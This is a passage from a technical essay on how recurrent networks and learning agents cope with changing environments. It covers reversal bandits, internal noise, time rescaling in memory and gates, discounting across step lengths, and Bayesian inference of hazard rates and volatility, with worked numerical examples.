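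A network that fails to reverse has not necessarily learned a sound policy. With payoffs this extreme, it gains almost nothing by counting past the first few outcomes. A cruder rule, which commits to a lever for the rest of the game once that lever is two outcomes ahead, picks the wrong lever in only one game in 362. It therefore loses about a quarter of a win per 100-trial game on average. If it waits for a lead of three, it is wrong in one game in 6,860. Training could hardly distinguish such a rule from accurate counting, but the rule never recovers after a reversal.

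Findling and Wyart describe their exact networks as essentially blind to changes after the first few trials, which seems more consistent with the crude rule. Mikulik and colleagues found that networks closely matched Bayesian agents, which suggests careful counting instead, but most of their bandits had less extreme payoffs, so counting remained useful for longer. Neither result establishes how the exact networks worked.

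Varying when the reversal occurs would show more clearly whether a network counts outcomes or commits early. A learner that counts needs about 5 contrary outcomes to switch if the reversal comes after 5 trials, and about 25 if it comes after 25. A network that commits early may never switch in either case. The test games should also last the full 100 trials used in training. With a reversal after 25 trials, a counting learner would switch around trial 50, leaving about 50 trials in which to observe the change.

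Recording the network's activity would also help. In a counting network, the activity that represents the choice should move a little closer to switching with every miss, even while the network keeps pulling the old lever. In a stuck network, that activity should move at first and then stop.

The games with repeated reversals are less useful for this comparison. The counting learner still chooses whichever lever is ahead, although each outcome at 80% and 20% is weaker evidence. One lever's lead grows for 25 trials, shrinks for the next 25 and then grows again, so the learner would choose the better lever about 51% of the time. A network that never changed its first choice would be right about half the time. Because the average scores are almost the same, only the timing of the switches could distinguish the two.

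Sound inference can be dangerous when its assumptions are wrong. If a lever really pays off 95% of the time, the chance of ten misses in a row is about one in ten trillion, yet the counting learner only subtracts ten from its total. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a general form of this weakness, in which a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if it knew the uncertainty there. The paper proposes training agents to behave differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge. Such an agent might treat ten misses as a sign that its assumptions no longer hold, even if it had never seen a reversal.

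### How internal noise changes what a network learns

Why would noise prepare a network for changes it has never seen? The error formula for learning at the wrong speed suggests an answer. Take a hidden value that never moves, and an agent whose memory picks up a random error $m_t$ at each step. With a constant learning rate $a$ and outcome noise $n_t$, the gap between the hidden value and the estimate becomes

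$$e_{t+1} = (1-a)\,e_t - a\,n_t - m_t$$

This equation has the same form as the one for a drifting value and a perfect memory, so the best learning rate is the same in both cases. If the outcome noise has a variance of 1, the best rate is 0.095 whether a variance of 0.01 comes from internal noise or from drift. An agent with an unreliable memory has to keep updating its estimate, which also helps it track a changing environment.

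Noise in the outcomes lowers the best learning rate. This may be why Findling and Wyart's networks benefited less from noise added to their inputs than from noise within their computations.

In the simple linear model, removing the noise after training leaves the learning rate unchanged and makes the estimate more accurate. This agrees with the result for networks trained on reversals, which improved without the noise, but contradicts the result for networks trained on fixed payoffs, which reversed more slowly without it. In the networks trained on fixed payoffs, the noise must also have affected the dynamics in a way that the model leaves out.

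Findling and Wyart argue that noise helps the network leave stable states. *Recurrence Resonance* (2024) shows this effect in simpler recurrent networks that had no task. Without noise, they stayed in one or a few attractors. A little noise let them jump occasionally between attractors, while a lot of noise made them jump more or less at random. The noisy bandit networks also performed best at a moderate noise level.

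The timing of the noise may also matter. Every unit received noise of the same size, but the noise affected the choice more when the network made a larger update. A reversal causes large prediction errors, which lead to large updates, so the choice becomes more variable when a change would help. Training with noise seems to produce this pattern, because Findling and Wyart did not see it when they added noise to networks that had trained without it.

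Noise is another possible explanation for the slower reversals. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) found in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* that networks trained with enough noise inside the activation function often perform best when some noise remains, in many cases about as much as in training. They tested this on tasks such as navigating a maze and tracking a position. This noise shifts the average activity at which the network settles, and training adjusts the weights to the shift. Removing the noise changes where the network settles and introduces a systematic error. Networks trained with noise outside the activation function performed best without noise.

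The networks of Findling and Wyart had noise inside the tanh function, so removing the noise could have had a similar effect. For example, if a single unit has a feedback weight of 1.1 and input noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average next activity is at most 91% as far from zero as its current activity, so its memory of the earlier state fades. Without the noise, the unit settles at either 0.5 or −0.5 and stays there, which might slow a reversal.

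An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the noise with its average effect, giving each unit the average of the tanh function over the noise it used to receive. The network would then have no randomness but roughly the same average dynamics. If it still reversed quickly, the shift in the settling points would explain most of the benefit. If it reversed slowly, random jumps would be the more likely cause.

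The shift cannot fully explain every case. Networks trained with reversals improved when Findling and Wyart removed their noise, whereas Eckstein and Srinivasan's networks often got worse, even on their training task. This may be because Eckstein and Srinivasan's networks had to produce exact values, so any shift in the output counted as an error, while a choice between two levers depends only on which one scores higher. Networks trained on reversals may also respond to misses strongly enough to switch levers regardless of where their activity settles.

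### Moderate noise in people

Findling and Wyart looked for a similar benefit in people. They analyzed data from 198 participants, after excluding another 32 for poor performance. Each participant played two blocks of 72 trials online, choosing between two options whose average payoffs drifted independently. To estimate each person's internal noise, they fitted a learning rule in which every update contained a random error proportional to the prediction error.

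Participants with moderate noise earned more than those with the least noise, which would not be expected if noise only did harm. The typical random error was 37% of the prediction error in the whole group, 27% among the 50 best performers, and 20% for the noisy networks.

This is weaker evidence than the network experiments, because nobody changed the participants' noise. People with little estimated noise may have differed in other ways, such as exploring less. The estimate also includes some behavior that is not random. Findling and Wyart, drawing on earlier work, attribute around 30% of the estimated noise to consistent biases. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of moderate noise is not limited to one kind of artificial network.

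### Does noise help a network infer the rate?

The noisy networks learned faster when the levers reversed, which Findling and Wyart describe as a form of meta-learning. The networks may have estimated how often the levers reversed, but, as with the gated networks, reacting to each change would also raise the average learning rate. Both proposed effects of noise, a fading memory and easier escape from a settled choice, would produce this pattern without such an estimate.

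The networks are also unlikely to have inferred how often reversals occur, because their training included no reversals and so gave them no chance to learn how frequent ones differ from rare ones. The noise level was also the same in every test, rather than adjusted to the pace of change.

Noise can help a network reproduce frequencies it has already learned. *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* (2026) studies a network that learned a set of events and then replayed them from memory. Without noise, the network replayed rare events too often or not often enough. Moderate noise brought their frequency close to the correct value at different levels of rarity. But the network had encountered those frequencies in training, so the result does not show that noise could reveal a new one.

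A longer game would test more directly whether the bandit networks learn the rate of reversal. If the levers reversed every 25 trials for several hundred trials, an agent that was learning the rate should need fewer misses to switch at later reversals than at the first, while an agent that only abandons a lever more easily should need about the same number each time. The episode would be longer than any in training, so the experimenter should also run a game of the same length with a single reversal near the end. If the network switched just as quickly in that game, the earlier reversals would not explain its speed.

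## Memory for stretched and compressed time

Time rescaling multiplies every duration in a task by the same factor. An agent may need no new knowledge about the task after rescaling if its memory represents the same events similarly at different speeds.

A fading memory lacks this property. Suppose a cue leaves a trace in a unit that keeps 98% of its activity at each step. The trace falls to 55% after 30 steps and to 30% after 60. An agent that has learned to act when the trace reaches 55% will still act at step 30 when the task runs at half speed and the right moment is step 60.

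### Cells spaced by a constant ratio

Kabir and colleagues gave their agents a memory from computational neuroscience, which they call CogRNN. Its first layer contains units that fade at different fixed rates. With input $f_t$ and decay rate $s$, each unit follows

$$F_{s,t} = e^{-s}F_{s,t-1} + f_t$$

The second layer combines units with neighboring decay rates, using weights that Kabir and colleagues calculated in advance. Each cell in this layer responds to a brief pulse by rising and falling once, with a peak after a set delay $\tau$. Let $x = t/\tau$ be the time since the pulse as a multiple of that delay. In the ideal case, the cell's activity is

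$$\frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{(kx)^{k+1}}{k!\;e^{kx}}$$

where the whole number $k$ controls how sharp the peak is. Apart from the factor $1/t$, only the ratio $x$ matters, so a cell that peaks twice as late also responds for twice as long. With $k = 8$, the standard deviation of the response is always a third of its mean time.

The peak times form a geometric series. Suppose that cell 0 peaks after 1 step and each later cell peaks 1.1 times as late as the one before. If one cue came 10 steps ago and another 30 steps ago, the activity has two bumps, near positions 24.2 and 35.7 in the row. Now double every duration, so that the cues came 20 and 60 steps ago. The bumps are near positions 31.4 and 43.0. Both have moved by

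$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 1.1} \approx 7.3$$

cells, and they are still 11.5 cells apart. If the cues themselves also last twice as long, the bumps keep their height. If each cue still lasts a single step, the factor $1/t$ halves both bumps.

Covering longer delays takes few extra cells in this scheme. About 74 cells cover delays from 1 to 1,000 steps, and seven or eight more extend the range to 2,000. In their most realistic task, Kabir and colleagues used only eight cells for the range from 1 to 1,000. Each cell peaks about 2.7 times as late as the one before it, so doubling all durations shifts the pattern by only 0.7 of a cell. The cells then sample the pattern at different points, so its shape is only roughly preserved.

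A decision layer that has learned to respond to particular cells can still make errors when the pattern shifts. Kabir and colleagues solve this with convolution and pooling. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position along the row, and pooling keeps the largest response wherever it occurs. The output is the same at every scale, but it no longer contains absolute durations. An agent with only this output cannot tell a 30-step interval from a 60-step one unless it can compare the interval with another duration, such as the pause before it must answer.

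### Learning at each scale and transfer between scales

Kabir and colleagues compared CogRNN with a simple recurrent network and an LSTM. They tested interval timing in the T-shaped maze with camera images and in a simpler version where one pulse marks the start of the interval and another the end. They also tested interval discrimination, where the agent sees two stimuli and reports which lasted longer, and delayed matching, where it sees a sample, waits, and reports whether a second stimulus matches it.

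Kabir and colleagues trained agents separately at time scales that differed by up to a factor of ten. In interval timing, for example, the intervals lasted from 30 to 48 steps at the fastest scale and from 300 to 480 at the slowest. All other settings stayed the same. CogRNN agents did well in every task and learned at about the same speed at every scale. The other networks learned every task except the maze with camera images, but their learning speed depended on the scale.

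These results measure how easily an agent learns at a new scale. A fifth task comes closer to testing how a frozen agent performs there. Agents trained to reproduce ten intervals, from 10 to 100 steps long, to within 20%. After 100,000 trials, CogRNN agents averaged between 60% and 100% accuracy on each interval. LSTM agents reached 100% at 10 steps but no more than 40% on any other training interval. On lengths between the training intervals, CogRNN agents scored at least 60% from 25 steps upward but only 20% at 15 steps, where LSTM agents scored 60%.

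Only one experiment tested transfer to a new scale directly. Kabir and colleagues trained agents with CogRNN, convolution and pooling on the simple interval-timing task for about 100,000 trials, then stretched time by factors of two and four without further training. The agents performed perfectly at both new scales, while agents with a simple recurrent network failed. The comparison did not include an LSTM, and the task only required the agent to watch and then answer. In the maze, the agent moves one centimeter per step, so stretching the intervals alone would not rescale its movement.

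The range of the cells also limits transfer. If the last cell peaks at 1,000 steps, an event that was 300 steps old in training would be 1,200 steps old after a fourfold stretch, and its bump of activity would move past the last cell. The learning algorithm also makes transfer imperfect, because it discounts future rewards per step and learns from segments of experience with a fixed number of steps.

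### How gates follow from changes of speed

CogRNN has fixed time constants, whereas a gated network can change how fast it forgets from one step to the next. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derive gates from the requirement that a network should cope with changes of speed. They start with an ordinary recurrent network in continuous time. Let $h$ be its activity and $A$ the new activity that it computes from $h$ and the current input:

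$$\frac{dh}{dt} = A - h$$

If the input arrives at $\alpha$ times its original speed, the activity must also change at $\alpha$ times its original speed, so the right-hand side becomes $\alpha(A - h)$. Returning to separate time steps gives

$$h_{t+1} = \alpha A_t + (1-\alpha)h_t$$

A leaky network keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its old activity at each step, so it forgets over roughly $1/\alpha$ steps. If each input now takes ten steps to arrive, the matching $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the network keeps 90% of its old activity at each step. An ordinary recurrent network has $\alpha$ fixed at 1, so putting a few blanks between its inputs can make an easy task impossible for it to learn.

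If the speed varies over time, a constant $\alpha$ is not enough. The network needs the current speed at every step and has to work it out from its inputs. Replacing $\alpha$ with a learned function $g_t$ of those inputs gives

$$h_{t+1} = g_t A_t + (1-g_t)h_t$$

which is the update of a simple gated network.

Tallec and Ollivier tested leaky and gated networks on a task that required them to output the previous character of a random sequence, which was slowed down by repeating each character. Leaky networks solved the task when every character was repeated equally often, but not when the number of repeats varied. Gated networks solved both versions.

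The argument works better for stretched time than for compressed time. As *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) explains, if time contracts so much that the data changes between two steps, the network never receives the data in between, and no gate can restore it.

The same reasoning suggests how to set gates before training. To remember for about $T$ steps, a unit needs a forget gate near $1 - 1/T$, which means a bias of $\log(T-1)$. A common default bias of 1 gives a memory of less than four steps, while a memory of 1,000 steps needs a bias of 6.9. In the "chrono initialization" of Tallec and Ollivier, each LSTM unit starts with a forget-gate bias of

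$$b_f = \log U, \qquad U \text{ uniform between } 1 \text{ and } T_{\max}-1$$

and an input-gate bias of $-b_f$. $T_{\max}$ is the longest delay that the designer expects to matter. In a task where networks had to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 750, this made learning seven times faster. It made almost no difference to predicting the next character in Wikipedia text, perhaps because recent characters matter most there.

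When initial memory lengths are drawn uniformly with $T_{\max} = 1{,}000$, about 90% of units start with a memory of more than 100 steps, compared with only a third when the lengths follow a geometric series. Uniform draws may suit tasks with long delays, but they leave few units for fast events.

### When a new speed needs new weights

Tallec and Ollivier define invariance as a property of a class of networks. For every network in the class and every change of speed, the class must contain a network that responds to the altered input as the first responds to the original. The second network may have different weights. Their derivation shows that most of the weights could stay the same, but only if the gate can compute the new speed from the input.

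Neighboring characters in the original sequence always differ, so when characters are repeated to slow the sequence down, a change of character always marks the next one in the original. A gate that opens only at these changes will work at any speed, as long as it stays nearly shut in between. Slower sequences need a more tightly shut gate, because a unit that keeps 99% of its activity per step still has 61% after 50 steps but less than 1% after 500.

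That might explain what happened when Tallec and Ollivier trained networks with 1 to 50 repeats per character and tested them with 100 or more. Accuracy fell from 100% to around 75% when the repeats were ten times longer than in training. Gated networks did better overall than ordinary recurrent networks, but their accuracy fell faster at the longest repeats. The ordinary networks never reached 80%, even within the training range.

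If the input contains no sign of the speed, the gates need new settings. Hirschi (2026), in *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, calculates them for systems that approach a changing target $X_t$ at a constant rate:

$$z_t = a\,z_{t-1} + (1-a)X_t$$

Running such a system $\gamma$ times as fast replaces $a$ with $a^\gamma$. An LSTM can follow the change if its forget gate moves from $a$ to $a^\gamma$ and its input gate from $1-a$ to $1-a^\gamma$. Moisture in dead wood behaves roughly like this, and thick logs respond more slowly to the weather than twigs:

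| Response time of the wood | Weight on the previous hour's moisture | Forget-gate bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.37 | −0.54 |
| 10 hours | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| 100 hours | 0.99 | 4.60 |

Hirschi then took an LSTM network trained on 10-hour wood and adapted it to wood with response times of 1, 100 and 1,000 hours. The method adds one number to all the forget-gate biases and another to all the input-gate biases. The resulting networks were about as accurate as those adapted by standard methods that change many more weights. The proof covers only simple lag systems and a simplified LSTM, so it does not guarantee that two numbers will be enough elsewhere. Finding those numbers also required measurements from the new kinds of wood, and an agent with frozen weights could not have made the change by itself.

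### Discounting and the length of a step

Memory aside, the best action can depend on the length of a step because agents usually discount later rewards. A discount factor of 0.99 means that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%. The agent then looks ahead about $1/(1-0.99)$, or 100, steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, that is 10 seconds. If the steps become 0.2 seconds long and the discount factor stays at 0.99, the agent looks 20 seconds ahead. To keep the horizon at 10 seconds, one new step must discount as much as two old ones:

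$$0.99^2 = 0.9801$$

*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* uses this rule for steps of any length. It also multiplies each reward by the step length, so that taking more steps does not by itself increase total reward. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) fixes the horizon in physical time and calculates the discount factor from it, which gives 0.98 in this example. Other settings of the learning algorithm may also need to change. *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2023) adjusts such settings to the step length for two common algorithms. On simulated and real robots, the adjusted settings did at least as well as the usual ones and never caused learning to fail.

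The usual formula also has a smaller mismatch, in that it leaves the first reward undiscounted even though that reward arrives a full step after the action. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that with a fixed step length this only multiplies the total by a constant factor and cannot change the best action. That factor depends on the step length, so it can matter when steps vary.

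These corrections apply during training. A frozen policy keeps the trade-offs it learned, so a perfectly scale-invariant memory can cause mistakes. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 after 10 steps or a reward of 2 after 60. At a discount factor of 0.99, these are worth 0.90 and 1.09, so it should wait for the larger one. If the world then runs at half speed but each step covers the same time as before, the delays double to 20 and 120 steps. The rewards are now worth 0.82 and 0.60, so the agent should take the smaller one, but it would keep waiting if its memory made the two worlds look identical.

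Kabir and colleagues suggest combining their memory with power-law discounting. If each reward's value is divided by its delay, for instance, doubling the delays of two rewards halves both values and leaves the preference between them unchanged. This discounting makes the agent consistent across time scales, but it is unsuitable for a designer who cares about rewards per second.

An agent can also learn several policies in advance. In *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Reinke (2020) trained a set of policies with different discount factors and recorded the reward each one earned and the time it took. When the time limit for a task changed, the agent picked the most suitable policy without further learning. Standard Q-learning needed about 3,000 episodes to relearn the same small navigation task for each new objective. But the agent had to be told the new objective, and discounting alone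 missed some of the best compromises between reward and time. A second version, which planned for a set number of steps, could find them.

The physics may also require a policy to act differently at different speeds. A car that approaches a barrier at twice the usual speed needs four times the distance to stop with the same brakes. If the policy's memory makes the faster approach look like the slower one, the car will brake too late. This problem would not arise if everything in the environment ran twice as fast, because the brakes would also be four times as strong.

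Acting less often can make an agent unstable even when the environment's speed hasn't changed. Suppose an agent steers toward the center of a lane by setting its sideways speed, per second, to 1.2 times its distance from the center at each step. With one-second steps, each correction carries it slightly past the center, to 20% of its previous distance. With two-second steps, each correction carries it past the center to 140% of its previous distance, so its swings keep growing.

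### Models that take step length as an input

An agent can avoid such mistakes if it knows how long its next action will last. *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that most world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions, learn at a single frame rate. Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, instead feed the step length $\Delta t$ to every part of the model except the one that encodes observations. The model predicts its next internal state as

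$$z_{t+\Delta t} = z_t + d(z_t, a_t, \Delta t)\,\bigl(\log_{10}\Delta t + 5\bigr)$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $d$ is a trained network and $\Delta t$ is in seconds. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Going from 2.5 to 50 milliseconds raises the last factor only from 2.4 to 3.7, and the network $d$ has to learn the rest.

Nhu and colleagues trained their time-aware model on nine simulated robot-arm tasks, drawing a new step length between 1 and 50 milliseconds for each episode. The comparison model trained only at the default of 2.5 milliseconds, and for longer steps it repeated its actions. The time-aware model did better across the range of step lengths without more training data. In a task where the arm opens a faucet, it succeeded about 90% of the time at 50 milliseconds. Models trained only at 10 milliseconds or more failed at every step length.

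This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of varied training from the benefit of knowing the step length. *RAR* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of video world models, comes closer. It trains models of two video games and a drone simulator at three frame rates each. It labels each stored frame with its physical time instead of its position in the sequence, so a one-second gap is represented the same way at every frame rate. The rate can change partway through without clearing the model's memory.

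They compared this model with two others. One had the same varied training but received the frame rate as an ordinary input, and the other used physical time labels but trained at only one rate. They measured whether motion in the generated video changed correctly with the frame rate. At unfamiliar rates within the training range, the average error was 4% for the full method, 16% for the model with the frame-rate input and 76% for the model trained at one rate. Physical time labels therefore did little without varied training. In one of the games, Counter-Strike 2, the model with the frame-rate input did slightly better overall than the full method. The full method was much less accurate outside the training range. At half the lowest training rate, its motion ran at 63% to 74% of the correct speed.

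*RoboJEPA* (2026) takes a simpler approach and resamples its robot recordings to a common rate, so the model only has to learn one step length. Resampling this way works only if the original frame rate is high enough. Some of the data has one frame per second, and dropping frames cannot raise that to five. The controller runs twice as fast as the world model and splits each planned movement into two equal parts.

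Policies can also gain from describing motion in continuous time. *ODE Policy* (2026) trained a robot policy to produce 20 actions per second and then ran it at 40 and 80 without retraining. The success rate was 94.8% at 20, 93.3% at 40 and 92.5% at 80. The policy plans its actions in batches that cover the same physical time at every rate, so the higher rates give a finer path but not necessarily faster reactions to surprises.

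*Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) trained policies with irregular gaps between decisions and tested them with regular ones. Its continuous-time method scored 405 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 77 for the standard algorithm it builds on. In *TARC* (2025), the policy chooses both an action and how many steps to hold it.

An agent can use a clock to measure how long its steps are, but not how fast a hidden parameter is changing. If the levers start swapping places ten times as often while the agent still pulls once a second, a policy that takes step length as an input receives the same step length as before.

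## Estimating the rate of change from experience

The outcomes an agent sees contain some evidence about how often the levers swap, which a clock can't provide. An agent that expects too few reversals gives low probabilities to much of what it sees, and one that expects too many is never confident enough about the next payout. By comparing the predictions from different assumed rates with the outcomes, an agent can work out which rate fits best. It can do this with frozen weights, because a network's activity can encode a belief about the rate just as it encodes a belief about the levers.

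### A bank of filters

The most direct method runs several copies of the hazard-rate update side by side. Each copy, or filter, assumes its own fixed $h$ and keeps its own belief about which lever is better. Before each outcome $x$, filter $j$ assigns it a probability $P_j(x)$. The agent then adjusts the weight $w_j$ that it gives to each filter:

$$w_j \leftarrow \frac{w_j\,P_j(x)}{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(x)}$$

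The agent's overall belief is the weighted average of the filters' beliefs. This is Bayes' rule applied to the rate of change, and it is exact if the true rate is in the bank and stays constant.

An agent uses a slow filter with $h = 0.01$ and a fast one with $h = 0.1$. The filters start with equal weights, and each initially assigns both levers the same probability of being better. The agent pulls lever A eight times and gets four payouts, then four misses.

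| After | Slow filter's belief in A | Fast filter's belief in A | Weight on fast filter | Combined belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four payouts | 98% | 94% | 45% | 96% |
| First miss | 92% | 66% | 51% | 79% |
| Second miss | 78% | 36% | 61% | 53% |
| Third miss | 54% | 17% | 70% | 28% |
| Fourth miss | 28% | 9% | 76% | 14% |

The payouts slightly favor the slow filter, because it was more confident in A. After allowing for an unseen reversal, the slow filter gives the first miss a probability of 0.263 and the fast one gives it 0.324, so the miss multiplies the odds in favor of the fast filter by 0.324/0.263, or 1.23. The third miss multiplies them by 1.54, because by then the fast filter favors B and the slow one still favors A. Together the filters take three misses to favor B, while the slow filter alone takes four and the fast one alone takes two.

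One apparent reversal has moved the odds on the fast rate from even to about 3 to 1. Stable periods are evidence against the fast rate, but they move the odds more slowly. It would take another 16 outcomes in a row favoring B to bring the odds back to even.

If the rate itself can change, the bank needs one more step, because after a long calm period the fast filter's weight may be so close to zero that it takes a long time to recover. In *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, people predicted which of two sources would produce the next tone. The study's learning model allows for changes in the hazard rate by including a fixed probability $K$ that the rate is redrawn on any trial. In the two-filter bank, this means mixing a fraction $K$ of the original weights back in at every step. With $K = 0.01$, neither weight can start a trial below 0.5%.

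A bank covers only the rates that its designer included. An agent that considers every possible rate needs more memory, because it has to track how many reversals there may have been. After $n$ outcomes, there could have been anywhere from 0 to $n-1$ reversals, and for each number either lever could now be the better one, so the agent has to store $2n$ probabilities, or 200 after 100 trials. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) describes this growth as unavoidable in exact models and derives approximations that need only a few variables. In *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (2010), Wilson, Nassar and Gold also let the agent infer the hazard rate along with the change points, even when that rate varies over time.

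An approximation that needs less computation combines a few simple rules, each of which moves its estimate by its own fixed fraction of the prediction error. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* reported that a small number of such rules described people's predictions best. Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018) disclosed in *Correction* an error that changed some of the paper's results.

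### Beliefs about volatility

An agent can treat volatility as another hidden quantity that changes over time, instead of choosing among a few fixed rates. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) used a Bayesian learner that tracks the probability of reward, how fast that probability changes (the volatility), and how fast the volatility changes. After a run of surprising outcomes, the learner raises its estimate of volatility and gives recent outcomes more weight.

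The hierarchical Gaussian filter, which Mathys, Daunizeau and colleagues (2011) introduced in *A Bayesian Foundation for Individual Learning Under Uncertainty*, makes such inference easier to compute. *Bayesian Workflow for Generative Modeling in Computational Psychiatry* describes a version for yes-or-no outcomes. The bottom level is the outcome itself, the middle level is the tendency towards one outcome or the other, and the top level, $z$, is the logarithm of the volatility. The middle and top levels both drift. The variance of each step at the middle level is

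$$e^{\omega} \cdot e^{\kappa z}$$

where $\omega$ and $\kappa$ are constants. The first factor sets a baseline and the second scales it up or down. If the baseline is 0.01 and $\kappa = 1$, a rise in $z$ from 0 to 2.3 increases the assumed drift variance tenfold, to 0.1. For continuous outcomes with a noise variance of 1, that would raise the best steady learning rate from 0.095 to 0.27.

The estimate of $z$ rises when the middle level moves more than predicted and falls when it moves less. The volatile Kalman filter of Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, similarly uses one error-correcting rule to update the estimated value and another to update the estimated volatility.

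All these models still need fixed assumptions at the top level to determine how quickly beliefs about volatility can change. If those assumptions are badly wrong, the agent may respond too late to a new rate of change or infer a new rate when the old one still holds.

Moens and Zénon (2019), in *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection*, start from forgetting instead. Before each observation, their model combines its latest belief with the belief it held before it had learned anything. A forgetting factor $w$ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions:

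$$\text{new prior} \;\propto\; (\text{latest belief})^{w} \times (\text{initial belief})^{1-w}$$

With constant $w$, the agent's memory covers about $1/(1-w)$ observations. For a lever with an unknown payout probability, the belief can be two counts, one for payouts and one for misses. Suppose the initial counts are 1 and 1 and the latest are 40 and 10. With $w = 0.9$, the latest counts become 36.1 and 9.1, and one more miss lowers the estimated payout probability only from 0.80 to 0.78. With $w = 0.1$, they become 4.9 and 1.9, and the same miss lowers the estimate from 0.72 to 0.63.

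The model learns the forgetting factor $w$ along with everything else. An observation that fits the latest belief raises $w$. One that is very unlikely under that belief lowers $w$, so the agent discards more of what it knew. The belief about $w$ has its own forgetting factor, which adds a third level. Unlike a hierarchy that only adjusts its learning rate, this model can return to its starting belief after a drastic change.

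### How long it takes to learn a rate

Estimating a rate takes many changes, however good the method. Suppose that the agent could see every reversal. It could then estimate the hazard rate by dividing the number of reversals, $k$, by the number of steps. For rare reversals, the typical relative error of this estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

so 25 reversals give the rate to within about 20%. At $h = 0.1$ they take about 250 steps, and at $h = 0.01$ about 2,500. Noisy payouts hide the reversals and make the wait longer.

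When the hazard rate $h$ is 0.01, an episode of 100 trials has no reversal 37% of the time. If there is exactly one reversal, a 95% confidence interval for $h$ runs from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. An agent that clears its memory after each such episode can't learn much about a slow rate, no matter how many episodes it plays.

A rough estimate is often good enough, though. A 20% error in a hazard rate of 0.01 adds only about 0.2 nats of log loss per 1,000 steps, even when reversals are visible. Large errors add far more loss, but they are quicker to detect. As calculated earlier, an agent that sees reversals needs only about 21 to 42 steps to tell a rate of 0.01 from 0.1 at odds of 20 to 1. A short episode may therefore be long enough to tell a slow rate from a fast one, but not to measure either precisely.

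With so little evidence, the agent's starting belief about the rate has a large influence. Suppose that this belief is worth $a$ reversals in $b$ steps. After $k$ visible reversals in $n$ steps, the estimate is

$$\hat{h} = \frac{a + k}{b + n}$$

Suppose an agent's starting belief is equivalent to having seen 5 reversals in 500 steps, which gives an estimated hazard rate of 0.01. If the true rate is 0.1 and the agent sees 10 reversals in 100 steps, its estimate rises only to 0.025. For a second agent, whose starting belief is equivalent to half a reversal in 50 steps, the same experience raises the estimate to 0.07. Both agents start with the same estimate, but the first gives it ten times as much weight. Training on a range of rates can therefore help both by changing the agent's initial estimate and by making the agent less certain of it.

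### Mistaking noise for change

These calculations assume that the agent knows how noisy its observations are. If it doesn't, it also has to work out how much of the variation comes from noise and how much from change.

The differences between successive outcomes can separate the two. For a hidden value that drifts with variance $q$ and outcomes with noise variance $r$, these differences have variance

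$$q + 2r$$

and the covariance between one difference and the next is $-r$. The covariance is negative because an unusually high outcome raises one difference and lowers the next. An agent can therefore read the noise from the covariance and then subtract it from the variance to find the drift.

An agent that considers only the variance can change its learning rate in the wrong direction. In the earlier example from Piray and Daw, with $q = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, tripling the noise variance raises the variance of the differences from 2.5 to 6.5. An agent that assumes $r$ is still 1 attributes the whole increase to drift and estimates $q$ at 4.5. It raises its learning rate from 0.5 to 0.84, when it should have lowered it to 0.33. The opposite mistake causes a smaller error here. If the drift variance triples and the agent assumes $q$ is still 0.5, it attributes the increase to noise and lowers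 its learning rate to 0.43, when it should have raised it to 0.69.

Piray and Daw found the same reversals in a full learning model when they disabled its ability to estimate either noise or volatility. With both abilities intact, the model estimated both quantities well and adjusted its learning rate in the right direction. The model resembles a filter bank, except that its members' guesses about noise and volatility change from trial to trial so that they can follow changes in either quantity. Each member, called a particle, runs its own Kalman filter using its current guess. The model gives more weight to particles that predict the outcomes well.

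The standard hierarchical Gaussian filter lacks this protection because it treats the noise at its lowest level as constant. Moens and Zénon showed the problem using 200 observations with a variance of 0.1, followed by 200 with a variance of 1. The hierarchical filter treated the lower variance as its baseline and the extra noise as volatility throughout the second half. Their own model also estimates the noise, and its estimate of stability fell only around the switch.

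Joint estimation takes time too. The differences between outcomes form what statisticians call a moving-average process, and the usual large-sample formula for such processes gives the relative error in the estimated learning rate. If the best rate is $a$, then after $n$ outcomes the error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2-a}{a\,n}}$$

With a noise variance of 1, estimating the rate of change to within 20% takes about 56 outcomes in the fast world ($q = 1$) and about 500 in the slow one ($q = 0.01$). An error of that size raises the tracking error by at most about 3%. Drift is quicker to measure than rare jumps because the hidden value moves at every step, but slow drift is still hard to distinguish from noise.

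Animals seem to distinguish somewhat between noise and change. Piray and Daw simulate an experiment in which rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock, which later became stronger. Rats that had just experienced a few trials without any shock learned about the stronger shock faster. Yet when a reward follows a cue only half the time throughout training, animals take longer to stop responding after the rewards end. Both histories contain surprises, but in the model a sudden burst after a stable period suggests change, while surprises spread evenly through training suggest noise.

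After a surprising change, healthy rats learned faster, but rats with damage to one part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about rewards and threats, learned more slowly. Piray and Daw attribute this to a loss of the ability to detect volatility, which leads the animal to treat change as noise. The result matches their model's most distinctive prediction well, but they fitted the model to the pattern after the experiments, and other explanations remain possible.

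### How much flexible learning rates gain

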